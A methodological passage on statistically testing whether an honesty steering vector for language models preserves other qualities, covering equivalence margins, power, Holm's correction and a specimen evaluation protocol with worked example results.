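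A researcher who has already seen the results can choose a margin that those results satisfy. *PRISM* (2026), a study of steering in models that use software tools, includes a 7-point margin that a reviewer suggested after the main results were known, and rightly labels that analysis exploratory. Researchers can instead report the tightest margin that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. If the win rate is 49% with a standard error of 2 points, the data rule out a fall of more than about 4.3 points from 50%, and readers can decide whether that is good enough. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops theory for choosing margins from the data without invalidating the test.

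To show that steering preserved five qualities, a vector must pass a test for each. If each test has 80% power and the results are independent, a vector that harms none of the qualities has only a 33% chance of passing all five. Raising the power to 95% increases this chance to 77%, but each win-rate test then needs about 1,080 comparisons. Testing more qualities for transfer increases the risk of a false gain. Five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one by luck. Luo and colleagues use Holm's method, which corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence when there are more tests.

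Finally, any successful benchmark can become a target. Bean and colleagues warn that researchers who keep trying to improve a score end up selecting methods that suit that particular test. A steering method tuned to leave MMLU scores unchanged could still damage abilities that MMLU doesn't measure. Keeping some prompts private and regularly writing new ones reduces the problem, but makes results from different years harder to compare.

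### A specimen protocol for an honesty vector

The protocol below tests whether an honesty vector preserves five other qualities and whether it improves any of them. The margins are examples, and developers should adjust them to the model's intended use.

| Quality | Test | Preserved if the 90% interval excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Human choice between answers to 1,100 everyday requests | A win rate of 45% or less |
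| Quality of fiction | Human choice between stories for 1,100 prompts, half with a character who lies | A win rate of 45% or less |
| Variety | Share of story pairs with the same premise, from 20 stories for each of 100 prompts | A rise of 5 points or more |
| Judgement | Human choice between answers to 1,100 dilemmas, based on how well each weighs the considerations | A win rate of 45% or less |
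| Multi-step reasoning | Accuracy on 1,200 mathematics problems with written working | A fall of 3 points or more |

The win-rate tests have about 95% power. So does the mathematics test, if steering changes whether the answer is correct on 10% of problems. A pilot study should check that 10% assumption and how many stories are needed to measure variety.

1. Choose the vector, layer, token positions and strength on separate prompts. Publish them with the margins and scoring instructions before the test begins.
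2. Confirm the gain in honesty on MASK, counting evasions separately from truthful answers. Add questions where nobody has pressured the model to lie, and paired prompts where the user is right in one and wrong in the other. Record stated confidence and abstentions, to see whether the model expresses doubt about the right answers.
3. Generate answers from the steered model, the unsteered model, and the unsteered model with a system prompt asking for honesty. Adjust the prompt on the separate prompts until it produces a similar gain in honesty. Add five random vectors with the same KL divergence on neutral text.
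4. Have people compare the steered and unsteered answers blind and in random order. Mix in 100 pairs in which one answer has a planted flaw, and treat the human results as uninformative if raters prefer the intact answer in fewer than 80 of them.
5. Check an LLM judge against 300 of the human comparisons, reporting kappa and including ties. Show it every pair in both orders, and test it on padded and reformatted copies of the same answers. If it passes, use it for the comparisons with the prompt and the random vectors.
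6. Continue 100 conversations for 20 turns, and report quality and repetition at turns 1, 10 and 20.
7. Repeat the automatic tests at half, one and a half times, and twice the chosen strength, counting empty and endless answers as failures.
8. For each quality, report "preserved", "harmed" or "inconclusive". "Harmed" means that the whole interval lies beyond the margin. Claim transfer only for a gain that remains significant after Holm's correction.

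The human comparisons in the table would take about 275 hours at five minutes each. Suppose the steered model wins 51% of the helpfulness comparisons, with a 90% interval from 48.5% to 53.5%, and 42% of the fiction comparisons, with an interval from 39.5% to 44.5%. In that case, the vector has preserved helpfulness without improving it and has made the model worse at fiction.
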